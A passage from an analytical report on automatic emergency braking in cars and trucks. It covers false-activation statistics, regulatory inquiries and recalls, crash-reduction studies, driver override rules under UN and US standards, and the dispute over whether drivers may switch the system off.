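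The second calculation gives the distance a tester must drive to show that false activations are rare. If they occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none over a distance D is e^(−rate × D), which falls to 5 per cent when rate × D is about 3. To show with 95 per cent confidence that false activations are rarer than one in 100,000 km, a tester therefore needs to drive about 300,000 km without one. If one occurs during the test, the required distance rises to about 474,000 km, and if two occur, to about 630,000 km.

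This table applies both calculations to several invented rates, again with one real emergency in 500,000 km.

| False activations occur once in | Share of interventions that are false | Distance without any needed to show that the rate is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 km | 91% | 150,000 km |
| 100,000 km | 83% | 300,000 km |
| 500,000 km | 50% | 1.5 million km |
| 5 million km | 9% | 15 million km |

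A manufacturer can easily afford to run twenty cars for 15,000 km each in a year, which gives 300,000 km of driving. The results apply to the cars on sale only if the twenty cars use the same software and drive on the same mix of roads in the same weather. If an update changes how the system detects objects, results from before the update may no longer apply.

Missed activations take far more driving to measure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system misses fewer than one emergency in ten, a tester needs 29 emergencies in a row without a miss. At one emergency per 500,000 km, that takes 14.5 million km, or a year's driving by almost a thousand cars. This is the main reason testers stage emergencies on a track. They still have to measure false activations on the road, because nobody can list in advance every shadow, sign or parked car that might trigger the brakes.

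### Logs from cars in use

A manufacturer with connected cars can collect such distances quickly. Its logs can record how often the brakes came on and how far the cars drove, the two figures needed to calculate a rate. It is harder to decide which activations were false.

Judging whether the system's decision was right requires reconstructing what was on the road. In its comments on FMVSS 127, the supplier Bosch warned that data from a recorder cannot show whether the decision was reasonable. Volkswagen said that judging this would usually require camera images, which most of its current vehicle designs could not process and store. NHTSA had considered requiring cars to record any emergency braking that reduced speed by more than 20 km/h, but it left this out of the standard. Regulators could have used these records to count such interventions, but the records would have omitted those that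 slowed the car less. They would also have omitted every case in which the system should have braked but didn't, because only braking would have triggered a record.

Analysts who have no images of an event can use the driver's reaction as a rough guide to whether the system was right to intervene. A driver who presses the accelerator during an intervention probably saw no danger. But some drivers press it by mistake, and others miss a hazard that the system detected correctly, so analysts who rely only on the driver's reaction will misclassify some events.

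Engineers can also run new software without giving it control of the brakes and count how often it would have braked when the driver carried on without incident. This lets them find false activations over millions of kilometres without endangering anyone. They learn less about missed activations, because the cars seldom meet a real emergency, and the method cannot show how a driver or the traffic behind would have responded to the braking.

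Independent studies have combined logs with video. For *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (2016), researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute followed about 150 trucks over more than three million miles and reviewed some 6,000 activations, including warnings and braking. Anyone can check the count because the analysts recorded the distance and applied one definition to every event. The trucks had an earlier generation of sensors, so the results do not apply to today's vehicles.

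A published distance means little without a definition of what counts as an incident. The Dutch authorities stated that Tesla's combined assistance had covered 24 million km "without any relevant incidents". At 95 per cent confidence, that would imply fewer than one incident per eight million km, but only for incidents the authorities counted as relevant, and only if they would have learned of every one.

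### What complaints can show

NHTSA's inquiry into unexpected braking by Teslas, which ran from February 2022 to July 2026, shows how much a regulator can do with complaints and where they can mislead. It covered about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA had 300 reports when it opened the inquiry, and received 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

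We can infer almost nothing from these numbers about how often the cars braked without cause. Suppose each of the 695,000 cars drove 20,000 km in 2024, or 13.9 billion km in total. The 45 reports then amount to one per 309 million km or so. If the cars braked without cause once every 50,000 km, this happened about 278,000 times that year, and drivers reported about one in 6,200 of these events. If it happened once every five million km, they reported about one in 62. The 45 reports are consistent with both rates, although one is 100 times the other.

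The share of drivers who complain also changes over time. Publicity about the inquiry probably contributed to the rise from 300 reports to more than 750 in its first three months, as drivers came forward about earlier events. Complaints had also risen after Tesla stopped using radar in 2021 and relied on cameras alone, which is a plausible technical cause. But they rose again after a recall for phantom braking that year, when more drivers had heard of the problem. Complaint counts alone cannot separate the effect of technical changes from that of publicity.

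The later decline in reports has the same weakness. Tesla released software updates in early 2022 to reduce the unexpected braking, and reports fell from 45 to three. The fall is large enough that the updates probably helped, but it does not show by how much, because some owners may also have stopped using cruise control, sold their cars or given up reporting.

NHTSA had better grounds for closing the inquiry than the count alone. Drivers reported that their cars slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) at motorway speeds without stopping. The cars stayed in their lanes, and the agency found that the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. Detailed complaints can establish what happened, even if they don't show how often it happens. However, the inquiry provides no evidence on emergency braking, because cruise control and combined assistance had commanded the braking.

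Other cases do concern emergency braking. In December 2019 Mazda recalled about 35,000 Mazda3 cars because a programming error could make them brake with nothing ahead. The 2021 Tesla recall covered nearly 12,000 cars after an update caused false collision warnings and, in some cases, emergency braking. In April 2024 NHTSA upgraded an inquiry into unexpected emergency braking by about three million Honda Accords and CR-Vs. The two recalls are stronger evidence of a fault than any number of complaints, because the manufacturer had found a cause. But they don't show how often the cars braked wrongly, and the number of cars recalled is only the number that might have the fault.

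The 600 replies to Joanna Peyrache's appeal in France cannot give a rate either, because nobody knows how many other drivers read it and had nothing to report. The French government has also raised the problem internationally. The United Nations document list for Regulation No. 152 includes a French paper of 16 September 2025, *Improving AEBS Reliability: Addressing false activation and driver intervention*. France proposed an amendment six days later. Germany's road research institute, BASt, submitted its own proposal for improving the emergency braking rules on 16 September. Testimonies are enough to justify this work, since a regulator can examine a type of failure before knowing how common it is.

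### Trucks

The evidence on trucks consists mostly of individual reports. NHTSA opened an inquiry into Freightliner trucks in May 2023, after 18 complaints that emergency braking had activated without a real obstacle. In some cases, the truck stopped completely in its lane. The inquiry covers roughly 250,000 vehicles and was still active in November 2026, according to Land Line.

The smaller number of complaints about the trucks, 18 compared with 300 about Teslas, does not show that the trucks brake without cause less often, because many truck drivers do not own their vehicles and may report a fault to their employer instead of the government. The consequences can also be worse for trucks. Other drivers do not expect a truck to be stopped in a motorway lane, whereas the Teslas in the closed inquiry slowed down and continued.

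Truckers who commented on proposed federal rules described activations caused by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a bend. With the shadow, the software detected an object that wasn't there. A guardrail is real, but on a bend it may lie straight ahead of the truck, so software that assumes the truck will go straight will predict a collision. The UN rules for cars include a curved-road test that checks for this second kind of error, but NHTSA left that test out of FMVSS 127.

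These reports support the truckers' demand for better testing. They do not show that emergency braking makes trucks more dangerous overall, because drivers have a reason to report false activations but seldom have a reason to report crashes that the system prevented.

The United States does not yet require automatic emergency braking on heavy trucks. *Heavy Vehicle Automatic Emergency Braking; AEB Test Devices*, proposed in 2023 by NHTSA and the trucking regulator FMCSA (Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration), would require it on vehicles above 10,000 lb (4.5 tonnes). The government's July 2026 agenda lists a supplemental proposal as still to come, according to Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging are on DOT’s to-do*. The agencies could use it to add a bend with a guardrail to the tests. Truck maker Paccar has issued its own recall concerning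 automatic emergency brakes.

### Crash statistics

The strongest evidence for emergency braking comes from comparing the crashes of cars with and without it. NHTSA cites IIHS estimates that the technology reduces front-to-rear crashes by 50 per cent and pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 per cent.

The 50 per cent figure matches a study by Jessica Cicchino of IIHS, *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (2017). She used police-reported crashes in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014. The systems were optional for many buyers, so she could compare cars of the same model with and without them. She counted crashes per insured vehicle year and adjusted for other influences on risk. Cars with both a collision warning and emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead half as often. Crashes of this kind that caused injuries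 were 56 per cent less frequent.

People who paid extra for a safety system may already have been more careful drivers, and no adjustment can rule that out completely. The comparison also combines the effects of warnings and braking. Cars with only a warning had 27 per cent fewer such crashes, so part of the 50 per cent reduction probably came from drivers responding to the warning.

In the same study, however, cars with the warning and emergency braking were hit from behind 20 per cent more often. Suppose a group of cars without the system runs into others 100 times and is hit from behind 100 times. With the system, those numbers would become 50 and 120, which is still 30 fewer crashes in all. Not all the extra crashes come from false activations, because a justified emergency stop can also surprise the driver behind. But the increase does support the carmakers' concern about rear-end collisions.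 It should shrink as more of the cars behind have emergency braking too.

Later results for front-to-rear crashes agree closely with Cicchino's. In 2025, PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share data with NHTSA, published an analysis of about 98 million vehicles. Emergency braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46 per cent for model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 per cent for 2021 to 2023. A sample of this size leaves little doubt that emergency braking prevents many crashes. But the analysis cannot show whether a particular car model is better or worse than average, or how often cars brake without cause and no crash follows.

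We also can't use these results to predict exactly what FMVSS 127 will achieve, because manufacturers designed the systems in both studies for less demanding tests. The earlier braking that the standard requires should prevent more serious crashes, but it may also cause more false activations. Researchers will have to repeat the comparison once enough cars that meet the standard are on the road. They will need a different method, because every new car will have the system and there will be no identical cars without it.

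The results for pedestrians are less consistent. PARTS found only a 9 per cent reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. It counted a broader group of victims and studied different car models, which may explain some of the difference from the IIHS figure. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), Cicchino found the reduction of 25 to 27 per cent overall, but no evidence that the systems helped on unlit roads at night, where the speed limit was 50 mph (80 km/h) or higher, or while the car was turning. NHTSA's track tests of 2025 models again found problems in low light and at high speed, so newer systems have apparently not solved them.

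## How a driver overrides an intervention, and when that fails

Since no test can rule out false activations, drivers need a way to correct them. An override works only if the driver acts early enough and the car responds to the pedal or steering input. UN rules describe these inputs in some detail for combined assistance but much more loosely for emergency braking.

### Overriding combined assistance

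Under UN Regulation No. 171, the driver's input must take priority for as long as the override lasts. UNECE has different rules for each control:

| Driver's input | What it overrides | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Braking harder than the system | Speed control | Speed control stays off until the driver takes a separate action |
| Accelerating harder than the system | Speed control | Speed control resumes, up to the current maximum speed |
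| Steering, with an effort of at most 50 N | Steering assistance | The override rules do not specify this |

Treating the two pedals differently makes sense. A driver who brakes hard has probably seen a danger, so the car should not speed up again by itself, whereas a driver who accelerates usually wants to go faster for a moment, perhaps to finish overtaking.

The brake pedal is only required to cancel speed control. The manufacturer may leave steering assistance on, so the car can keep steering after it stops keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead. A driver who feels the wheel moving could easily assume that speed control is still on.

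A driver can end unwanted braking by combined assistance with either pedal. Briefly braking harder than the system turns speed control off, and it stays off after the driver releases the pedal, but the car loses more speed, which is a risk if another vehicle is close behind. Pressing the accelerator stops the braking without slowing the car further, but speed control resumes when the driver releases the pedal, and the car may brake again if the shadow or mirage that caused the braking is still ahead.

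A force of 50 N is roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. On a steering wheel with a radius of 19 cm, it produces a torque of 9.5 Nm. Most drivers can manage that, though it takes a firm pull. Manufacturers may set the limit below 50 N, and they may let the driver make small corrections, such as steering around a pothole, while the assistance continues.

A driver can also accelerate past the country's highest speed limit, above which combined assistance is not allowed to operate. The manufacturer must design the car to stay controllable when this happens, for example by not ending steering assistance while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

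### Overriding emergency braking

For emergency braking, Regulation No. 152 is much less specific. According to its introduction, the driver can take control at any time "through a conscious action", such as steering or an accelerator kick-down (pressing the pedal to the floor). The binding paragraph requires a way for the driver to interrupt both the warning and the braking. The driver may do this through "any positive action" that indicates awareness of the emergency. The paragraph lists a kick-down and operating the direction indicator as examples, but not steering.

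The manufacturer decides which actions count and lists them for the technical service, which attaches the list to the test report. The paragraph specifies no pedal travel, steering angle, force or maximum delay, and it does not require the manufacturer to give drivers the list. Steering may therefore stop the braking in one approved car but not in another. The 2012 European rules for trucks and buses, *Requirements and tests for the type-approval of motor vehicles*, give the same two examples.

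The wording suits a justified activation better than a false one. A driver who steers around a stationary car is aware of an emergency. During a false activation there is no emergency, and the driver presses the accelerator because the road is clear, but the pedal signal may be the same in both cases.

UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 152 de las Naciones Unidas* (2024), which includes amendments up to September 2023, keeps this paragraph but adds a condition elsewhere. The limits on impact speed now apply only if the driver makes no input that could interrupt the braking. If the indicator is on the manufacturer's list and a driver signals a lane change just as a pedestrian steps out, the car no longer has to meet those limits. The condition makes sense when the driver is already avoiding the obstacle, but drivers also signal when they have not noticed one. Further changes proposed in 2026 cover road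 grip and deactivation, among other things, but GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) lists no change to the override paragraph.

One reason to include steering in the list is that tyres share their grip between braking and turning. On a dry road that allows 0.9 g in total, a car braking at 0.85 g has only about 0.3 g left for steering. Moving 1.8 m sideways then takes about 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.85 seconds at the 5 m/s² assumed earlier. If the system releases the brakes when the driver steers, the grip used for braking becomes available for steering. But if the driver has misjudged the gap, the car hits the obstacle at a higher speed.

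Emergency braking stays on while combined assistance is active, because UNECE does not allow combined assistance to suppress it. This makes unwanted braking harder to correct, because a driver who cannot tell which system is braking does not know how hard to press the accelerator. A moderate press must override combined assistance, but emergency braking may require a kick-down, which means pressing the pedal to the floor. A kick-down should override both systems if the manufacturer has listed it as an override, but it also requests full acceleration as soon as the brakes release.

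### How software infers the driver's intention

The car measures how far and how fast the driver moves each pedal, how much torque the driver applies to the steering wheel, and how quickly the wheel turns. Software typically compares these values with thresholds, and may also require an input to last for a minimum time or coincide with another signal. If the input meets these conditions, the software reduces the braking or steering command, either at once or gradually.

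If the thresholds are too high, the car ignores a deliberate override, as could happen when a driver presses the accelerator only halfway so the car doesn't leap forward. If they are too low, a startled reflex counts as an override and the car stops braking in front of a real obstacle.

Hard braking can produce such an input by itself. At 8 m/s², a lower leg and foot weighing 4.5 kg push forward with a force of about 36 N unless the driver braces them, and some of that force may go into the accelerator pedal. The software can filter out brief presses by waiting before it responds, but if it waits 0.3 seconds during a false activation at 8 m/s², the car loses another 9 km/h.

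Manufacturers seldom publish the thresholds for overriding an intervention. According to Tesla's owner's manuals, emergency braking stops if the driver turns the wheel sharply, accelerates hard, or presses and releases the brake pedal. The manuals give no figures for "sharply" or "hard".

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving-simulator experiment in which the driver gained full control of the steering once their torque exceeded 0.2 Nm. On a wheel with a 19 cm radius, that is about 1 N at the rim, or one-fiftieth of UNECE's limit. A hand resting on one side of the rim could exceed this threshold, so it would probably cause many unintended overrides in a real car.

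Wang and Zhou studied takeovers on real roads and counted steering as a driver action only if the car registered the driver's force on the wheel and the wheel was turning faster than 2 degrees per second. They used this rule to analyse recordings, not to control a car, but it shows how a second condition can exclude a hand just resting on the wheel.

A fully pressed accelerator does not prove that the driver wants to accelerate, because some drivers press it when they mean to brake. Older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely to do this than other generations, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'*. UN Regulation No. 175, in force since June 2025 according to the United Nations, covers systems that prevent the resulting sudden acceleration. It therefore treats flooring the accelerator as a possible mistake, while another UN regulation gives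 it as an example of a conscious action.

Emergency braking and pedal-error systems rarely conflict in practice if pedal-error systems act mainly when a car is manoeuvring. ISO, the international standards organisation, has drafted a test of pedal-error systems at creeping speed, whereas emergency braking must work from 10 km/h for vehicles and 20 km/h for pedestrians. Germany nevertheless suggested in September 2025 that the UN examine emergency braking in connection with pedal-error control, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that Germany and Japan then proposed a working group on emergency braking, which scheduled its fourth meeting for November 2026.

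### Whether the driver can respond in time

When France raised false activations at the UN in September 2025, the carmakers' organisation OICA replied that pressing the accelerator is one way to suppress unwanted emergency braking (GlobalAutoRegs, *Improving AEBS Reliability*, 2025). The pedal can stop the braking, but how much this helps depends on how soon the driver presses it.

To override a false activation, a driver has to notice the braking, check that the road is clear, choose the accelerator and press it. This probably takes at least the 0.7 seconds that Hamberg and colleagues estimate for human braking, because checking that the road is clear takes time. In the closed US inquiry, Teslas typically slowed by 16 to 32 km/h. If they braked at 5 m/s², the braking lasted 0.9 to 1.8 seconds, and many of these events would have ended before a driver who needs 1.5 seconds could respond.

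A late override can endanger a following car. For example, two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, 20 m apart, when the front car's automated system brakes at 8 m/s² for no reason. The front driver overrides the braking and then holds the reduced speed. The driver behind begins to brake after one second.

| Override takes effect after | Speed lost by the car in front | Braking the car behind needs to avoid a collision |
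|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | 20 km/h | 1.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 43 km/h | 4.2 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 72 km/h | 8.0 m/s² |
| Never | 100 km/h | 9.5 m/s² |

An override after 0.7 seconds removes most of the danger. If the override comes after 1.5 seconds, the driver behind has to brake firmly, and if it comes after 2.5 seconds, that driver needs nearly all the grip of a dry road. Without any override, the cars will usually collide.

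An override can reduce the harm from a false activation, often by a lot, but cannot make it harmless, because the speed lost before the driver responds may already be enough to cause a crash. Overriding can also be the wrong decision. If half of a system's interventions are false, as in one of the invented examples in the previous section, a driver who always presses the accelerator will cancel a justified intervention half the time. With a missed activation, the driver has nothing to override and has to notice the danger and brake without help.

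### What drivers do in real takeovers

Wang and Zhou recorded 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. About two-thirds involved factory-fitted assistance, and the rest involved openpilot, an add-on assistance system. To analyse driver behaviour, they selected 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in lane or following another vehicle, and excluded planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights.

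In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the assistance switched off. The median interval between the driver's action and the switch-off was 0.08 seconds. This suggests that the assistance usually switched off quickly when the driver braked or steered. However, the recordings include only cases in which the assistance switched off, so they cannot show how often an attempted override failed completely.

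The interval also doesn't cover use of the accelerator, which can stop false braking without slowing the car further. Wang and Zhou left it out because its effect varies between cars. In some, pressing the accelerator overrides the assistance for a moment, and in others it ends the assistance.

Taking over did not immediately end the danger, and the time to collision often fell further after the switch-off. The researchers estimated that in about a quarter of the takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, the conflict had not resolved after five seconds. They counted a conflict as resolved when the time to collision returned to its earlier value, or the car stopped closing, for at least one second.

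Time to collision can fall, though, even when the driver is braking hard enough to avoid a collision. It stops falling only when the driver's deceleration exceeds that of the vehicle ahead by at least the closing speed squared divided by the gap. With a closing speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 40 m, that difference is 2.5 m/s². Avoiding a collision takes only half that difference, 1.25 m/s². A driver who brakes at 2 m/s² behind a vehicle travelling at constant speed will therefore avoid a collision, even though the time to collision falls at first.

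Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found that the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle in its path in 323 of them. In 40 per cent of those 323, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover. They selected these events because they were dangerous, so the percentage does not apply to takeovers in general.

### Sharing the steering or handing it over

George and colleagues compared two ways of dividing steering between the driver and the automation. In haptic shared control, both apply torque to the wheel at the same time, so the driver feels what the automation is doing and can correct it continuously. In traded control, only one steers at a time. The automation gave up control when the driver's torque passed 0.2 Nm, and gradually took it back after the torque had stayed below that value for more than a second.

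The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. They wore virtual-reality headsets and drove at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-way rural road, overtaking slower vehicles amid oncoming traffic. They controlled only the steering. After one manual drive, each completed four drives with shared control and four with traded control, in random order. Once in every assisted drive, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning.

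Drivers' reaction times were 1.33 standard deviations longer with traded control than with shared control, and their maximum steering torque was 0.57 standard deviations higher. They also came slightly closer to the motorcyclist, as measured by the minimum time to collision.

The reaction-time result may partly reflect how the researchers measured reactions. They recorded a response under shared control when the driver's torque began to oppose the automation's, but under traded control when control passed to the driver. They had also warned participants that the automation could cause collisions, so drivers who trust their own car may react more slowly. The designs were not state of the art either, and the traded version, for example, gave no audible warning.

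The study also measured torque conflict, which occurs when the driver and the automation push the wheel in opposite directions. The researchers multiplied the two torques, so the value rises when either side pushes harder. They found no clear difference in conflict between the two designs, but the more conflict there was on a drive, the less the driver felt that the car had understood their intentions.

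The data confirmed only this link out of 15 predicted between driving behaviour and drivers' ratings. With so many tests, a link could easily appear by chance, but the p-value of 0.001 makes that unlikely. The automation followed a pre-recorded path and understood nothing about the driver, so drivers' sense that a car understands them can come from how lightly it resists.

### What meaningful human control adds

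George and colleagues designed their questions around meaningful human control, the principle that people should remain in control of automated systems and responsible for them, even when the systems act by themselves. Under this principle, a system's behaviour must follow the reasons of the people concerned, and responsibility for that behaviour must be traceable to at least one person.

Earlier researchers derived four practical properties from these conditions:

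- the system has clear practical and moral limits, and stays within them;
- the driver and the system have compatible representations of each other and of the situation;
- the driver has enough ability and authority to control the outcome;
- at least one person is responsible for the system's actions and knows it.

A force limit covers only part of the third property. A 50 N limit gives the driver the authority to overrule the steering, but the ability to do so also requires enough time, attention to the road and knowledge of which control to use. During a one-second false activation, a driver may be unable in practice to override the brakes despite having full authority over them.

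Participants felt responsible under both designs, and George and colleagues connect this with the concern that people blame drivers for crashes the drivers could not prevent. The fact that a driver could override the system is therefore weak evidence of fault. An investigator would also have to show that the driver had time to do so.

The principle is harder to apply than a force limit because it does not specify how much ability is enough. Drivers' own reports do not settle this either. In the experiment, drivers who reacted later tended to report more control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A car could therefore score well on a questionnaire and still leave its driver too little time, so a test has to measure that time directly.

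### A test procedure

A tester first needs the software version and the manufacturer's list of actions that interrupt emergency braking. The following tests should be run on a closed track, with a soft target for emergency braking and preferably a robot to make the inputs repeatable. The speeds are suggestions, and those for emergency braking are within the range in which Regulation No. 152 requires it to work.

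| Input | Speed | What to record | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake harder than combined assistance, then release | 50, 90 and 130 km/h | Whether speed control and steering assistance stay on | Speed control resumes without a separate action |
| Press the accelerator while combined assistance is slowing the car, then release | 50, 90 and 130 km/h | Pedal travel, delay and later speed | The car keeps slowing, or later exceeds the current maximum speed |
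| Steer against the assistance in both directions, on a straight and in a bend | 50, 90 and 130 km/h | Peak force at the rim and any sudden movement | The force exceeds 50 N, or the car swerves when the assistance gives way |
| Make each listed input during emergency braking | 30, 45 and 60 km/h | Delay before the braking eases | The braking continues beyond the chosen time limit |
| Rest a hand on the wheel or briefly touch the accelerator during emergency braking | 30, 45 and 60 km/h | Whether the braking continues | The braking stops |

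The override paragraph sets no time limit for emergency braking, so the tester has to choose one in advance. At 8 m/s², the car loses about 3 km/h every tenth of a second. As with missed activations, the tester needs 29 successes in a row to show that an override fails less than once in ten attempts.

Testing whether people would respond to false braking in time requires human volunteers, because a robot cannot show this. The volunteers must not know when the car will brake, a computer must trigger the false braking, and the track behind the car must be empty. The main measurement is the time from the start of braking until the driver's input takes effect.

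The example with two cars 20 m apart gives one possible limit. If the driver behind should never have to brake harder than 5 m/s², the value UNECE uses to define an imminent collision, an override of braking at 8 m/s² must take effect within about 1.7 seconds. The tester should report how many volunteers override the braking in that time, since an average would not show the slowest drivers.

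## Whether drivers may switch off emergency braking and lane keeping

A driver whose car brakes for the same bridge every morning may not want to rely on an override. Switching emergency braking off before setting out would prevent the false activation but leave the car without emergency braking for the rest of the trip. UN rules let manufacturers provide an off switch. The US standard, FMVSS 127, prohibits one in most vehicles, starting with those built from September 2029.

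Whether an off switch does more harm than good depends mainly on how often drivers would use it and on which trips. Neither side in the American dispute has good figures on this.

### The American ban and its exceptions

FMVSS 127 prohibits manufacturers from installing a control whose sole purpose is to turn off emergency braking. NHTSA's 2023 proposal would have applied the ban only above 10 km/h, the speed at which the system has to start working. The agency also asked whether to permit a switch like the one many cars have for electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Several cities, including Philadelphia and Houston, supported a ban, while many carmakers and suppliers wanted a switch.

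The words "sole purpose" allow controls that deactivate emergency braking as a side effect, such as those for selecting tow mode or low-range four-wheel drive, an extra-low gearing for slow off-road driving. The manufacturer may design the car to turn emergency braking off in these modes, or whenever another active system would interfere with it. Emergency braking may also turn itself off after detecting a malfunction, as long as a warning lamp alerts the driver.

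Emergency braking must be on again after the next start. The only exception is for low-range four-wheel drive. NHTSA explained in 2024 that some vehicles engage it with a mechanical control that the electronics cannot reset.

Only law enforcement vehicles may have a dedicated switch for turning off emergency braking. Police officers sometimes use their own car to stop a suspect's, and they drive in tight formation in escorts and processions. Emergency braking could interfere with both. NHTSA therefore allows manufacturers to fit a switch, or others to add one after the sale, if a law enforcement agency owns the vehicle. It expects the agency or the seller to disable the switch before anyone else takes over the vehicle.

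Ambulances and other emergency vehicles get no such exception. NHTSA pointed out that emergency services may modify vehicles they own, as they already do with warning lights. The Richmond Ambulance Authority supported the ban.

### What UN and EU rules allow

UN Regulation No. 152 does not require manufacturers to let drivers switch off emergency braking, but it sets conditions for those that do. Under the original 2020 text, switching it off must take at least two deliberate actions and must be impossible above 10 km/h. The car has to warn the driver that emergency braking is off and turn it on again at the next start.

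The speed condition makes the switch a poor remedy for false activations. A driver whose car has just braked without cause on a motorway cannot switch the system off until the car has almost stopped. The driver could instead switch it off before setting out, but would then have no emergency braking in any town along the way.

The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 lets drivers switch off emergency braking and emergency lane keeping, which steers a car back when it is about to leave its lane. Drivers must switch off each system separately, through a sequence of actions, and both must return to normal operation the next time the car starts. Drivers must also be able to silence the audible warnings easily without switching off the automatic steering or braking. These rules do not cover combined assistance, which stays off until the driver turns it on.

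FMVSS 127 covers only braking. No US safety standard decides whether a driver may switch off lane keeping, so that depends on the manufacturer.

UN rules require two deliberate actions to switch off emergency braking, but a proposal from April 2026 would close a gap in them. In some cars, emergency braking goes off automatically when the driver switches off stability control, so if that takes one press of a button, a single action disables both. The proposal would require at least two actions in this case too, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary. The change would apply to the original version of the regulation and to the first series of amendments, and drivers would keep the ordinary switch.

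### The carmakers' cases and NHTSA's answers

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation and Volkswagen petitioned NHTSA in 2024 to permit an off switch, and listed situations where automatic braking could be inappropriate or dangerous. NHTSA refused in November 2024, and some of its answers are much better than others.

The Alliance argued that on a race track the system might brake during a fast manoeuvre and endanger nearby cars, because it may not be able to tell a track from a public road. NHTSA replied that the law covers vehicles made primarily for public roads, however else their owners use them, and that a manufacturer can build a track-only car without emergency braking. That works for companies that make racing cars, but someone who takes an ordinary sports car to a track needs a mode that turns emergency braking off as a side effect. A track mode that also relaxes stability control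 would probably qualify, since it has another purpose.

Drivers off road have to manoeuvre around obstacles that the car may try to brake for. The Alliance asked NHTSA to extend the low-range exception to any off-road mode, because many electric and all-wheel-drive cars can drive off road but have no low-range gearing. NHTSA considered this unnecessary, since the standard already lets other modes deactivate emergency braking as a side effect. The only difference is that cars without low-range gearing must turn emergency braking on again at the next start, which seems a small burden for a driver who can select the mode again.

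Towing is a stronger case for deactivation. Hard braking can make a trailer without its own brakes swing round and push the towing vehicle sideways. NHTSA acknowledged this danger and expects manufacturers to design cars that detect a trailer and turn emergency braking off automatically. It expects the same for snowploughs, which can block the sensors. NTEA, an association for the work-truck industry, described a manufacturer whose vehicles already turn emergency braking off when someone attaches the plough blade and back on when they remove it.

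A kayak on the roof is harder to detect because it has no electrical connection to the car. The Alliance warned that the end of a kayak or ski rack hanging over the windscreen could trigger the brakes without registering as a malfunction. NHTSA answered that "a well-designed AEB system" would detect the load and deactivate itself, but it cited no test. IIHS had told NHTSA about two cars that indicated no problem, one with a misaligned radar after a crash and the other with a crooked camera after a windscreen replacement. These examples cast doubt on NHTSA's answer, because a car that misses a fault in its own sensors may also misinterpret a kayak.

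The petitions also mentioned parades, car shows and cycling races, in which cars move close to people and other vehicles. Parades should seldom be a problem, because they usually move at walking pace. FMVSS 127 requires emergency braking only above 10 km/h, so a manufacturer can leave it inactive at lower speeds. Support cars in cycling races drive much faster, but NHTSA did not address them separately. It said only that unusual circumstances did not justify an off switch. Yet it had accepted driving in tight formation as a reason to give the police one. NHTSA may have treated the police differently because an exception is easier to restrict when an agency owns the cars.

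NHTSA's case against an off switch is weakest on roads that cause false braking. MEMA, a suppliers' association, said that drivers of many existing cars can turn off emergency braking when particular objects or structures predictably trigger it. Truck drivers have described such structures, including guardrails on bends. NHTSA replied that a switch was not the solution to manufacturers' engineering problems. It is reasonable to expect manufacturers to fix those problems, but that does not help a driver who has to pass the structure tomorrow. Automatic deactivation does not help either, because the system has not detected anything wrong.

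Hyundai's American technical centre argued more generally that a manual switch would also cover situations nobody has thought of yet. Any list of exceptions will leave some situations out, and NHTSA's broad wording about other vehicle systems covers only the ones a manufacturer has foreseen.

### The court challenge

On 17 January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation petitioned the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia to review the whole of FMVSS 127, as amended (*Petition for Review*, 2025). The petition gives no reasons. According to a Reuters report carried by Boursorama, the Alliance considers the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology, and objects in particular to the requirement to avoid vehicles ahead at up to 100 km/h. The ban on off switches is therefore at stake mainly because it is part of the same standard.

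Both sides have also appealed to drivers' interests. National Law Review reports that the Alliance's president, John Bozzella, said in November 2024 that the standard would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". In Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule*, the organisation's director of safety advocacy, William Wallace, called the lawsuit "profoundly disappointing" and said that people should be able to trust emergency braking at various speeds and at night. Fewer drivers would want to switch off a system that worked as well as Wallace wants, while Bozzella's complaint is about the frustration drivers would feel if it didn't.

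The court has not considered either argument. It suspended the case in February 2025 at the Department of Transportation's unopposed request, and the case was still pending in November 2026. If NHTSA moves the deadline to 2031 as proposed, manufacturers will be allowed to install a switch for two more years.

### What Volkswagen's data show

The petitioners' main evidence that a switch does little harm came from Volkswagen, which had collected data in Europe on over 12 million trips by more than 30,000 cars that met Regulation No. 152. According to NHTSA, the petitioners reported that drivers had deactivated emergency braking more than ten times in 0.2 per cent of the cars. From this they concluded that less than 0.005 per cent of all trips involved a deactivation.

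The second figure, 0.005 per cent of 12 million trips, comes to 600 trips. That equals ten deactivations in each of 60 cars, and 60 cars is 0.2 per cent of a fleet of 30,000. NHTSA's account does not explain how the petitioners arrived at their figure, but the match suggests that they multiplied 60 cars by ten. If so, the figure is roughly a minimum, although they presented it as a maximum, because each of the 60 cars had more than ten deactivations and the calculation leaves out every car that had between one and ten.

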